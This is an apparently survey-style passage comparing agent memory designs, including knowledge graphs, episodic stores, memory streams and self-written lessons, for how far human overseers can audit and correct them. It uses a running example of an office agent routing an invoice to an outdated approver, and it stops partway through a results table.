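A-MEM is a graph in a looser sense. Each node is a note containing the original message, its time, and keywords, tags and a description written by a language model. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A-Mem* that predefined schemas limit an agent because it can only file new knowledge under existing categories. The model therefore compares each new note with the most similar existing ones and chooses which to link to it. The links have no labels, so a person can see that two notes are connected but not how. The agent retrieves notes by similarity, usually ten at a time.

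A new note can also make the model rewrite the descriptions, keywords and tags of neighbouring notes, which Xu and colleagues call memory evolution. The rewritten note replaces the previous one, so an overseer can't see which description the agent had when it acted. The model doesn't rewrite the original message, so an overseer could at least check whether the current description still matches it.

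### Two time lines for invoice 118

Keeping old links makes it possible to ask about the past, but one date per link isn't enough. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes valid time, when something was the case, from transaction time, when the system recorded it. Zep stores a start and an end for both. Suppose Dana took over the approvals on 10 January and the agent heard about it on 12 January. If the extraction works as intended, the graph looks like this after 5 March:

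| Approver | Held from | Held until | Recorded on | Invalidated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 January | 1 March | 12 January | 5 March |
| Eli | 1 March | | 5 March | |

To find out who the approver was on date *d*, one selects the link for which

$$t_{\text{valid}} \le d < t_{\text{invalid}}$$

where a blank end date counts as later than any *d*. These are the second and third columns. For 3 March the answer is Eli.

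To find out whom the agent took for the approver on that date, one uses the last two columns:

$$t'_{\text{created}} \le d < t'_{\text{expired}}$$

For 3 March, this selects Dana. The auditor also has to ignore the end date of 1 March in her row, because Zep didn't write it until 5 March. A query that required Dana's link to meet both conditions would return no approver, although on 3 March the agent's record listed Dana with no end date.

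Together, the two answers suggest that invoice 118 went to the wrong approver because the agent's memory was out of date. To confirm that the agent used Dana's link, the auditor would still need a log of what it retrieved.

#### Where the dates come from

The last two columns are more reliable because the program fills them in as it changes the graph. The other two depend on what people mention and how a language model interprets it. Zep instructs the model to use the message's date as the start date if a fact is in the present tense. Suppose the message of 5 March had been "Eli approves this supplier's invoices now." Eli's link would start on 5 March and Dana's would end that day. The graph would then wrongly give Dana as the true approver on 3 March, with no sign of the error in either link.

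Expressions such as "last Friday" cause a related problem, since the date someone mentions an event differs from the date it happened. *Graph-based Agent Memory* describes TReMu, a system in which the agent writes short Python programs to do the date arithmetic. Zep uses a language model to convert relative dates. When facts conflict, Zep gives priority to the newer information, so a mistaken statement to the agent on 8 March that Dana was the approver could invalidate the correct link to Eli.

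#### Using the dates in an answer

Reviewers disagree on how well Zep uses the dates it stores. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) says it correctly answers where a user lived in February even after the user has moved. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) says it ignores time during retrieval. Each describes part of the design. Zep searches for facts by shared words, similar meaning and distance in the graph, then passes the best matches to the model with their date ranges. The agent will answer the February question correctly only if the old address is among those matches and the model reads the dates correctly. An auditor with access to the database can avoid both uncertainties by querying the date fields directly.

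The company's own tests suggest that weaker models have trouble reading the dates. Rasmussen and colleagues used LongMemEval, a benchmark with conversations of about 115,000 tokens, to compare Zep with giving the model the entire conversation. With GPT-4o, Zep raised the overall score from 60.2% to 71.2% and the score on questions about changed facts from 78.2% to 83.3%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, Zep lowered the score on changed facts from 76.9% to 74.4%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

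### How often these graphs are wrong

A test that checks only an agent's final answers can't show whether the memory was wrong or the model misused it. The benchmark *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. Its long conversations contain about 15,000 memory points, which are items annotated as something the system should store or change.

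Their examples show how plausible the errors can look. One user says they used to dislike parrots but are now fascinated by them, and the memory system stores that the user dislikes parrots. In another conversation, the assistant misremembers the user's supportive friends as Linda and Mark. The user replies with the right names, Linda and Joseph, but the system still stores Mark.

*MemReader* (2026) reports how Zep and the paper's own small language models for extracting memories performed on the shorter version of the benchmark. The table below also includes an earlier experiment from Nakos and Forbus's paper, in which Companion learned facts by reading Simple English Wikipedia.

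| Step | System | Result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Companion | 71.4% of extracted facts correct | Nakos and Forbus |
| Extraction | MemReader, 4B model | 96.57% of expected items found | *MemReader* |
| Updating | Zep | 47.28% correct, 0.42% hallucinated, 52.31% omitted | *MemReader* |
| Updating | MemReader, 4B model | 94.55% correct, 5.12% omitted | *MemReader* |
| Question answering | Zep | 55.47% correct, 21.92% hallucinated, 22.62% omitted | *MemReader* |

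The 71.4% figure is the share of extracted facts that were correct, whereas 96.57% is the share of true facts that the system found. Companion extracted 976 facts, so if the 71.4% rate applied to all of them, about 280 were wrong.

Zep's result for updating matters most for inspection. Zep rarely made a wrong update, but it missed more than half of the updates it should have made. If Zep missed the update on 5 March, the graph would still list Dana as the approver with no end date, and the entry would look current to an overseer. The overseer couldn't detect the omission from the graph alone, but could by comparing it with the original messages, which Zep keeps.

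These numbers come from a paper by a competitor, which had an interest in its own models doing well, and independent tests might give Zep a different score. Still, the gap between omission rates of 52% and 5% suggests that the extracting model makes a large difference and that missed updates aren't inevitable with this kind of memory.

There is less evidence on merging and conflict detection. HaluMem doesn't score the merging of duplicate entities separately, and Rasmussen and colleagues give no error rate for it. The updating score is the closest measure of conflict detection, but it doesn't distinguish failing to detect a new fact from failing to detect that it contradicts an old one. Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026), in *Memanto*, cite a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench, on which every method failed when recognising a conflict required combining several facts. The invoice example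 could easily become such a case, because "Eli now holds the hardware budget" contradicts Dana's role only when combined with the fact that the budget holder approves the invoices.

Errors in extraction limit what a better search can achieve. HippoRAG finds relevant passages by starting from the entities in a question and following links outward. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* concludes that many of its remaining errors come from entity extraction, not from the graph search. Chen and colleagues claim that graph structure makes memory systems more prone to hallucination, because an update may change some nodes or links and leave others inconsistent with them. They make this claim while reviewing earlier systems and give no measurement that isolates the effect of the graph. Some of them work for MemTensor, which develops a rival memory system.

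### What a triple leaves out

Suppose Dana approves the supplier's invoices only up to €5,000 and not while she is on leave, and the agent learned this from a colleague who wasn't quite sure. The triple "supplier's invoices, approved by, Dana" records only that she approves them. A designer could add a node for the approval and link it to Dana, the limit, the exception and the colleague. Queries can then retrieve these details, but a person has to read several links to recover one sentence. Richer logical languages can also express such conditions, but inference is generally harder.

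As a compromise, Zep stores a sentence with each link. If the extracting model includes the €5,000 limit in that sentence, both a person and the agent's model can read it. But a graph query can't use it, so an overseer who wanted every approval with a limit above €1,000 would have to search the sentences.

Scone handles exceptions with cancel-links. It contains the facts that birds are flying things and that penguins are birds, and a cancel-link from "penguin" to "flying thing" stops penguins from inheriting flight. Chen warns that cancelling can lead to ambiguities. Companion's microtheories don't allow cancelling between contexts, which makes it easier to say which facts hold in which context but forces people to be careful about what they state in general terms. Scone also has contexts, similar to microtheories, for knowledge that holds only in some setting. Its "Harry Potter universe"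 context inherits the general knowledge that humans have two hands and adds that wizards can use magic.

Procedures fit triples badly because their steps have an order and only make sense together. *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents its memory as one that people can attach to any language agent. It uses whole statements and whole procedures as nodes. A statement such as "The cup's lowest price is $0.99" is linked to the concept "cup", and a procedure for finding a product's lowest price is linked to that goal. Both kinds of node are also linked to the records they came from. In the office, a person could start at the concept "Dana" and read complete sentences about her, with their conditions intact, but could no longer query the relations inside a sentence, such as who approves what.

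#### Typed records

Memanto stores each memory as a separate record rather than in a graph. Each record has one of thirteen categories, a time, a confidence level and its provenance. The confidence and provenance are meant to distinguish what a user stated explicitly from what the agent inferred. In the office example, they would mark "Dana approves hardware purchases" as the agent's own generalisation. Abtahi and colleagues also want the system to flag contradictory memories instead of silently overwriting one of them.

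The category is useful because it can limit how a record is used. *Always-On Agents* classifies every stored item as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act, and warns that nothing in a typical language agent stops a lesson from silently overwriting a fact. A category label prevents this only if the program also rejects such writes.

Abtahi and colleagues report that Memanto scores 89.8% on LongMemEval and 87.1% on LoCoMo, and argue that graphs add delay and cost for little gain. But they built Memanto themselves, and they say Zep has no conflict detection, although Zep's paper describes it in detail. Mem0's graph brings only a modest benefit, which is better evidence that graphs add little accuracy. Memanto retrieves records by similarity, however, so it is a weaker choice for an overseer who wants every record about Dana.

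#### Knowledge Cards

*Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) addresses a different weakness of automatically built graphs. Nobody has checked them, and the meaning of their labels depends on how the extracting model interpreted them. Each Knowledge Card covers one limited topic, such as a particular machine fault. Its terms come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each term and its relations to others. Every claim has a source, and the card states the conditions under which its reasoning no longer applies. A card counts as authoritative only after a domain expert approves it, and later versions replace it without erasing it.

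Ferreira's main example is an agent that decides whether a vibration alert on a wind turbine justifies sending a maintenance crew. The card describes damage to a gearbox bearing and links it to a typical vibration with a confidence of 0.93. It gives the diagnosis in several forms, including a plain description for engineers and a formal rule for logic programs. Under the rule, which has a confidence of 0.89, the bearing has this fault if the vibration exceeds 2.0 g, the amount of iron particles in the lubricant is rising and the turbine is in its rated mode. If somebody greased the bearing within the previous 48 hours, the card is invalid, and the agent should ask a person instead of deciding alone.

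The forms are supposed to express the same inference, but in the example they don't quite match. A structured version between the description and the formal rule requires more than 15 parts per million of iron particles, but the rule omits this condition. The rule also omits the greasing condition, which appears only in the separate list of boundaries. A program that applied the rule without checking that list would diagnose a fault on a freshly greased bearing. Whoever edits a card therefore has to update every form, and the expert who signs it has to compare them.

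So far Ferreira has built only initial prototypes, for the energy and pharmaceutical industries. The cards seem best suited to important knowledge that changes slowly, since each new version takes an expert's time. For the office agent, a card could state Dana's €5,000 limit and include an instruction to ask someone when she is on leave. The card would still have named Dana on 3 March, because an expert had signed it in January and nobody had reported the change. However, the auditor could find the version that applied to invoice 118 and see who had approved that version.

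## Episodic stores, or records of what happened

A semantic graph states what is the case, such as who approves an invoice. An episodic store states what happened and when. The office agent's store might include these entries:

```
20 February   Dana approved the supplier's invoice for 40 laptops.
3 March       The agent sent the supplier's invoice 118 to Dana.
5 March       A colleague wrote: "Eli took over from Dana on the 1st."
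```

These entries stay true when responsibilities change. Dana did approve the laptops, and invoice 118 did go to her, so an auditor can use the entries as evidence long afterwards. But no entry specifies who should approve the next invoice. The agent has to work that out from the records it retrieves, and how it retrieves them causes much of the difficulty for an overseer.

### Snapshots in Soar

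The Soar manual's chapter *Episodic Memory* says that an episode contains the whole top state, which is everything in working memory except the subgoals Soar sets up at an impasse. Laird describes one episode per decision, but episodic memory is off by default, and once switched on, it records an episode only when the agent issues a new output command, unless configured otherwise. To save space, Soar stores only what has changed since the previous episode.

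The default settings also leave out the parts of working memory that hold results from semantic and episodic memory, because these can be large and change often. Suppose the agent looked up the approver in semantic memory on 3 March. The episode would contain invoice 118 and the command that sent it to Dana, but not the retrieved fact, unless a rule had copied that fact elsewhere in the top state. A designer who expects audits can change this setting.

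To recall an episode, the agent builds a cue, which is a partial description of the situation it is looking for. Soar scores each episode that shares at least one feature with the cue:

$$\text{score} = b \cdot n + (1-b) \cdot a$$

Here *n* is the number of matching features and *a* is the sum of their activations, numbers that let some features count more than others. The setting *b* balances the two, and by default the score is *n*. *Part VIII* of the Soar tutorial gives an example in which an episode matches two of a cue's three features. The score is 2, or 0.67 when divided by the size of the cue.

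Counting matching features can select the wrong episode. Suppose the cue describes an invoice that came from the supplier and went to Dana, but in one episode the agent handled two invoices, one from the supplier to Eli and one from another firm to Dana. Both features are present, but on different invoices. When every feature matches, Soar therefore also checks whether the cue as a whole fits the episode's structure. If no episode passes, Soar still returns the most recent of the highest-scoring episodes and flags the failed check. An agent whose rules ignore the flag could wrongly conclude that the supplier's invoice went to Dana.

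A Soar agent can limit its search to a period, exclude particular episodes, and step forwards or backwards from the one it found. An overseer can have better access than the agent, because Soar keeps its episodes in an SQLite database. If the database is on disk, any standard SQLite program can search all of it. Soar can also print a single episode or show which episodes a query considered and how each scored. It doesn't forget episodes, and it recreates them almost exactly as it stored them. By default, though, reinitialising the agent erases them all, so an auditor who arrives later might find no record of what happened before.

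### The memory stream and its score

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes an episodic store for simulated characters that a language model controls. Each character has a memory stream, a running list of what it has perceived, written as sentences. The whole stream would distract the model and wouldn't fit in its context window, so the program scores every memory against the current situation and passes on a selection:

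$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency decays exponentially. Reading notes on *Generative Agents* give the factor as 0.995 per hour, which halves a memory's recency in a little under six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by a language model. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding *q* of the current situation and the embedding *m* of the memory:

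$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

It is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The program then rescales each of the three measures so that its lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, all three weights are 1 in the released version.

Suppose the supplier's next invoice arrives on 10 March, and the agent's only memories are the three entries above, each written at the same time of day as the invoice arrives. The recency values below follow from the dates, but the importance ratings and similarities are made up. Each cell shows the value before and after rescaling.

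| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana approved the laptops | 0.115 → 0 | 7 → 1 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 1.87 |
| Invoice 118 went to Dana | 0.431 → 0.73 | 3 → 0 | 0.86 → 1 | 1.73 |
| Eli took over from Dana | 0.548 → 1 | 4 → 0.25 | 0.55 → 0 | 1.25 |

If the program passes on the best two memories, the model receives two about Dana and none about Eli. The colleague's message is the newest, but it mentions neither the supplier nor invoices, and the model that rated it gave it a low importance rating.

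If that model had rated the message 8, the message's score would have been 2.00, the highest. The laptop memory's score would have fallen from 1.87 to 1.67, below that of invoice 118, although nothing about the laptop memory had changed. Rescaling compares each memory with the others, so changing one record can change which of the others the model receives. An overseer could use a log of the three components to find which ones made a score low, but not to learn why the rating was 4 or the similarity 0.55, because neural networks produce both numbers without an explanation.

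*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this formula. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also combines importance ratings from a language model with weighted retrieval. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates how people travel around a city, refines the relevance term by matching memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. It adds recency and importance to each kind of match. A keyword search for "Dana" would match all three entries in the example, including the message about Eli.

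A memory stream contains both observations of events and general conclusions that characters write back into it. An auditor would have to separate the two before using the stream as evidence.

### What a similarity search leaves out

Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, measured how often a search misses something the agent needs. They divided the unedited conversations in the LongMemEval benchmark into segments by topic and checked whether the retrieved segments contained all the evidence for each question. With one embedding per segment, the five top-ranked segments contained all the evidence for 64.68% of the questions. The top twelve did so for 82.55%, which still left more than one question in six without some of the evidence.

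This happens partly because one embedding has to represent a whole exchange. An assistant's replies tend to be much longer than the user's messages, so they can dominate the embedding. If the colleague had mentioned Eli in the middle of a long exchange about delivery dates, the embedding would mostly reflect the delivery dates.

Cai and colleagues' system, Threader, computes separate embeddings for the user's messages, the assistant's messages and the whole segment. It also runs a keyword search, and another model then compares the question with the text of each promising segment. With twelve segments, Threader found all the evidence for 93.40% of the questions, and the share of correct answers rose from 84.0% to 90.6%. Retrieving single messages instead of segments lowered that share to 85.8%, apparently because a message often needs the messages around it to make sense. Retrieving more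 segments eventually stopped helping, as irrelevant text accumulated.

These results are good for an agent that has to answer questions, and it has a sensible reason to retrieve only a few segments. But an overseer of the office agent who wants every record about Dana has no list to check the search results against. Cai and colleagues could tell when a search had missed some of the evidence because the benchmark's designers had marked it in advance.

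Better embeddings may not solve the whole problem. According to theoretical work cited in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026), retrieval with a single embedding per record has limits that no engineering can remove. As a simplified example, suppose each embedding is just one number, and three records have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. No query can have records 1 and 3 as its two nearest, because record 2 is always nearer than one of them. Real embeddings contain far more numbers and allow many more combinations of records, but in a large enough store some combinations still can't be retrieved.

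### Moving records in and out of the context window

MemGPT (2023), which continues as Letta, lets the model choose which records it sees, whereas a fixed program chooses them in the designs above. Lacasse and colleagues describe the language model as moving its own memory between the context window and external storage. The idea comes from paging, which operating systems use to move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk.

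For the office agent, this could mean saving the message about Eli as the context window fills up and fetching it when the supplier's next invoice arrives. The model would have to identify the message as important both times. An overseer would need a log of everything the model saved or fetched.

Later systems differ in how much memory work they leave to the agent. AgeMem, according to Lacasse and colleagues, gives the agent memory operations as ordinary tools. In OpenAI's Dreaming, whose third version dates from June 2026, a background process continuously writes a profile of the user from past conversations and adds it to every new session. Lacasse and colleagues object that users can't inspect that process. In their own system, MOSS, a separate scribe agent saves everything that leaves a window of about 35,000 tokens. The main agent therefore can't lose a message by failing to save it,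 but it still has to find the message again.

### Logged queries in MOSS

MOSS keeps conversations as plain text files and never alters them. The scribe divides the text into segments and enters each one in a database with its time, a summary, the people mentioned, the concepts it touches on and its emotional tone. When a question arrives, the agent decides which of these fields matter. A component called the QueryProfiler turns that decision into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If MOSS ran the office agent, a query about Dana might look roughly like this:

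```
SELECT time, summary
FROM segments
WHERE people LIKE '%Dana%' AND time < '2026-03-04'
ORDER BY time;
```

The database runs the query without embeddings or a language model and returns every matching segment. The agent can reformulate the query up to fifteen times in the current version before it answers. MOSS logs each query and its results. An auditor can also rerun a query and will get the same rows unless the database has changed.

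However, the rows are only as complete as the labels. If the scribe fails to recognise that "she" in a message means Dana, the query above will miss that message, though an overseer could still find it by reading the original file. Lacasse and colleagues also caution that only the execution of a query is reproducible, since the agent may formulate the same question differently next time.

By June 2026, one scholar had used MOSS every day for about a year. It held 110,183 conversation segments, containing about 44 million tokens and going back to October 2024, and a catalogue of 163,494 files. This account comes only from the system's developers, Lacasse and colleagues, who had run no benchmark and made no controlled comparison with systems such as Mem0 or Zep. The logged SQL retrieval had also been in use for less time than the system itself, since the May 2025 version had no SQL and the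 database dates from that autumn.

The deployment shows that a person can work with such a memory for months, but it does not measure accuracy. Lacasse and colleagues value the memory mainly because they can trace a wrong answer to a bad query or a gap in the index and fix it. They also claim that an auditor can establish why the system gave any particular answer. That claim is too strong, because the log shows only which records the model received, and the model may have ignored some of them.

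### Inferring a belief about Dana

An overseer can read every record and still not know what the agent believes. Suppose a query returns all 14 of Dana's approvals, and every one was for hardware from the same supplier. The records fit "Dana approves this supplier's invoices" and "Dana approves hardware purchases" equally well. The agent could act on either, depending on which episodes it retrieves and how the model generalises from them. To test which rule it follows, an overseer could give it a hardware invoice from a different supplier and see whether it sends the invoice to Dana.

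Soar's episodic memory has no mechanism for generalising either, as Laird acknowledges. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (Mohan and Klenk, 2022) adds a separate memory to Soar that forms general concepts by comparing similar experiences. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) uses episodes to teach verbs to a robot arm. After an instructor has guided the agent through the steps of "store", the agent can review each instruction in episodic memory along with the changes that followed it. Chunking then turns what the agent works out into rules. An overseer can read those rules to see what the agent has learned, and compare them with the episodes they came from.

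A capable language model can do much of this generalising when it answers. On LongMemEval's questions about a user's preferences, Threader scored 63% with the small model GPT-5 nano, compared with 100% for MemOS, a system that prepares its memories in advance. With GPT-5 mini, Threader reached 97%. But when the model works out a preference from raw records each time, it leaves no stored statement for an overseer to read or correct. An agent that writes down its conclusions leaves such a statement, but risks recording a wrong conclusion.

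### Correcting a true record of a mistake

When a belief becomes false, someone should replace it. But the entry for 3 March accurately records a mistake, and changing "Dana" to "Eli" would make the entry match the office's rules but no longer be true.

It is better to leave the entry unchanged and attach a dated, signed annotation: "Wrong approver. Eli took over on 1 March, and the agent was told on 5 March." The same applies to mistaken messages. If a colleague writes on 8 March that Dana is still the approver, the record of that message is accurate even though the message is wrong. An episode needs correcting only if it misreports the event, for instance by wrongly giving the invoice number as 181. Even then, the original entry is worth keeping next to the correction, because the agent may have acted on it. However, a request to delete personal data requires removing the record even if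 it is accurate.

Annotations may need more dates than valid time and transaction time. Suppose the purchasing department writes an announcement on 27 February that Eli takes over on 1 March, and a colleague forwards it on 5 March. Lacasse and colleagues distinguish these three times, and add the times when the memory learned or revised a fact and when it indexed it. They are still working on a single structure for all these times.

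The annotation also has to reach the model with the record. If the program stores it as a separate memory, a similarity search may return the record without it, as the search in the worked example missed the message about Eli. If someone adds it to the text of the record, the program has to compute a new embedding, or the search will keep matching the old wording. It is safer to put the annotation in a separate field that the program always prints below the record.

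Editing a Soar episode directly in the database could also alter the later episodes that depend on it, because Soar stores only the changes between episodes.

Dana's 14 earlier approvals are accurate, so a search for errors wouldn't flag them. But they outnumber the one message about Eli, and an agent that retrieves a few of them may keep sending Dana invoices. Adding a note to each saying that her role ended on 1 March would help, but someone first has to find all 14. A database query can do that if the labels are right, but a search for the five most similar records will miss at least nine.

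## Notes, lessons and skills that agents write for themselves

An agent that has worked out from 14 records who approves an invoice can write down the answer, such as "Dana approves hardware purchases", to avoid repeating the work. The note is quicker to read than the records, and an overseer can easily correct it. But experiments suggest that language models that keep revising their own notes often make them worse.

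Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, distinguish three stages of such memory. Storage keeps the record of a task, written τ, almost unchanged. Reflection turns one record into a critique or a correction. Experience extracts general rules *K* from a batch of similar records, and the rules have to be much shorter than the records put together:

$$|K| \ll \sum_{\tau \in \text{batch}} |\tau|$$

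The agent's note about hardware belongs to the last stage. Any rule this short omits most of what the records contain, so its quality depends on what the model leaves out, which in this case included the supplier.

### How agents write lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that writes lessons after every task. A language model first judges whether the agent succeeded, based only on the task and the record of what the agent did. It then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer text. Before a new task, the system retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. It stores new lessons without changing the old ones.

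Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops and forums. It raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. A memory of past task records raised the rates less, to 42.1% and 42.6%.

ReasoningBank judges whether a task succeeded without access to the true outcome. If it had judged the handling of invoice 118 on 3 March, it would probably have recorded a success, because the agent looked up the approver and sent her the invoice. The resulting lesson would have recommended Dana again.

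ExpeL, another system that extracts rules from past tasks, gives each rule a vote count. The count rises when the model agrees with the rule or edits it.

ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, collects its lessons in a playbook. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, explain, it divides the work into three roles. A Generator attempts the tasks, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a Curator turns them into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often the Generator found it useful or misleading. In the office agent's playbook, one might look like this:

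```
[17]  helpful: 6   harmful: 0
Dana approves hardware purchases.
```

Ordinary code then merges new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. ACE doesn't let a language model rewrite the whole playbook, because an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, lost accuracy that way. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

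*RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for narrow branches of work, for families of tasks and for everything the agent does. A lesson should move to a broader playbook only when several branches support it, because a rule that helps with one family of tasks may harm another. With this design, the note about Dana would have applied only to that one supplier until invoices from other suppliers confirmed it.

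Some agents save what they learn as program code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, kept a library of small programs that had worked, and could call them again or build larger ones from them. An overseer who can program can read and test such a skill before the agent uses it again, but the agent still decides when to call it.

Many coding agents also start each session by reading an instruction file, which lists conventions and warnings in plain text. People write the file, and the agent may add to it. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a more general memory tool from Anthropic that lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. An overseer can open such files in any text editor, but can see earlier wording only if somebody kept a copy.

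### Lessons compared with production rules

The expert who taught MYCIN a new rule had to check a faulty translation of his sentence and correct it with editing commands. If he had been editing a playbook, he could have added the sentence directly.

The playbook has no program that matches its lessons to cases. An interpreter compares the conditions of Rule 1 with every invoice, so an overseer can establish in advance which invoices the rule covers. No program determines whether the note "Dana approves hardware purchases" covers a software licence that comes with a laptop. The search has to return the note, and the model has to decide that it applies and then act on it, which it may not do. Some systems give each lesson a "when to use" line, but the model has to interpret that line as well. This looseness also helps, because the model can apply a lesson to a case its writer never thought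 of, whereas MYCIN's experts had to state every condition.

Editing a lesson can change what an agent does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the ACE group) showed this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. A language model had condensed 128 perfect purchases into eight workflows. The eighth was an instruction to keep turning the pages of search results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable".

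Zhang and colleagues deleted that workflow and left the other seven alone. GPT-5.4 mini then completed 14 of 50 purchases instead of 7, and GPT-5 mini completed 23 instead of 18. Clicks to another page of results fell from 421 to 181 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 559 to 246 for GPT-5 mini. Each condition was run only once, so the gain in purchases is uncertain, but the large fall in clicks would be expected if the agents had been following the workflow. The result is encouraging for overseers because a person could read the memory, find the harmful item and remove it, and the agents then behaved differently.

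It is less encouraging that the bad workflow came from 128 examples without a mistake in them.

### Nineteen puzzles GPT-5.4 could already solve

The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The model receives pairs of coloured input and output grids and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. Every puzzle combines one of six ways to select objects, such as taking those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring them.

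Zhang and colleagues picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles and try them again. In one version the model consolidated the whole set in a single update. In the other it updated its lessons after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly. By the tenth round of the second version, accuracy had dropped from 100% to 52.6%, or 10 of the 19. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but according to the body, about 54% is the share it still solved.)

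In one such run, for example, only one lesson was left after ten rounds. It was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle in which it only had to erase every object of one colour. With the lesson in its context window, the model looked for a frame and got all ten test grids wrong. It got all ten right without the lesson, by writing an eight-line program.

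The fall from 100% exaggerates the damage. Puzzles chosen because a model solved them all probably include some that it solved by luck, so a second attempt would go worse even without a memory. A wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time gives a fairer estimate. On these, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs, although it had solved each of them at least once without memory.

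Consolidating everything at once does less harm than updating puzzle by puzzle, but probably still some. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% in the main run, but Zhang and colleagues also report ten repeats, with what appears to be the same setup, that averaged 70.0%, compared with 55.8% for puzzle-by-puzzle updates.

### More experience, worse lessons

The same thing happened on more ordinary tasks. On WebShop, an agent scored 0.64 with workflows condensed from 8 examples, but 0.20 with workflows condensed from 128 examples, the same as with no memory.

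ALFWorld simulates household chores, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote ten tips for these chores, and the much weaker GPT-5 nano revised them 200 times as new examples arrived. A third model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of 48 chores with the original tips, 22 with the final version and 19 with no tips. An early version included the useful advice that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside, but a later revision removed it. Of the 38 final entries, 21 contained an instruction to light the target with a desk lamp, which only 8 of the 48 chores require, and two entries were identical. In a related run, GPT-5 nano merged 50 entries into one in a single revision, and the number of chores Qwen completed fell from 37 to 24.

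#### Keeping the episodes instead

On ALFWorld, the agent did better with records of its past episodes than with lessons drawn from them. GPT-5.4 mini completed 91% of the chores with past episodes in its context window, compared with 75% using ACE, 57% using Dynamic Cheatsheet and 52% without memory. On AppWorld the differences were smaller, and lessons sometimes worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of the tasks with ACE but no more than 70% with episodes. In both benchmarks a language model had summarised each episode beforehand, so the results are evidence against merging episodes into general lessons, not against summarising itself.

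Zhang and colleagues also let agents decide whether to keep an episode, delete it or turn it into a lesson. The agents filled their store of episodes and wrote few lessons. They did as well or better with lessons disabled.

These results are a good reason to keep the original episodes, but they don't settle what the office agent should do, because the benchmarks don't test what happens when episodes go out of date. A correct solution to a grid puzzle stays correct, whereas Dana's 14 approvals became a poor guide on 1 March.

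### Why the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The first is that models group together experiences that don't belong together. When an agent could choose what to keep, it took 71 updates and 568 examples before its stored episodes covered all six types of puzzle. When it had to write a lesson after every eight examples, it often merged different types. This merging added two extra steps to one lesson about objects inside a frame, which were to look for a matching shape outside the frame and then mark the centre of the object inside.

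Lessons also lose the conditions under which they hold. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, one memory included the lesson that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance, which is bad advice for an agent that has to freeze water. The note about Dana lost its supplier in much the same way. When the agent kept one memory across 15 ScienceWorld tasks, it collected overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as when it started a new memory for each task. A language model labelled the entries, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

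The third cause is the opposite problem, where a lesson fits only the narrow run of examples it came from. After many updates on one type of puzzle, agents still solved the puzzles they had seen but failed on simple variations. One of ACE's lessons on ALFWorld was to finish a task by taking the vase from the desk, which doesn't help an agent that has to examine a CD on a shelf.

An overseer who knows the work could spot the advice about the vase, but other bad lessons are harder to recognise. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts along with the successful ones, it wrote detailed instructions for shifting the strokes of "glyph-like objects". No puzzle of that kind existed, and the model had apparently inferred the rule from a recurring piece of its own faulty code. The instructions are clear and specific, so only someone who knew all the puzzle types could tell that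 they don't apply to any of them. ReasoningBank also learns from failures, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that system.

#### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its lessons after each example, and measured accuracy on new puzzles after 400 updates.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
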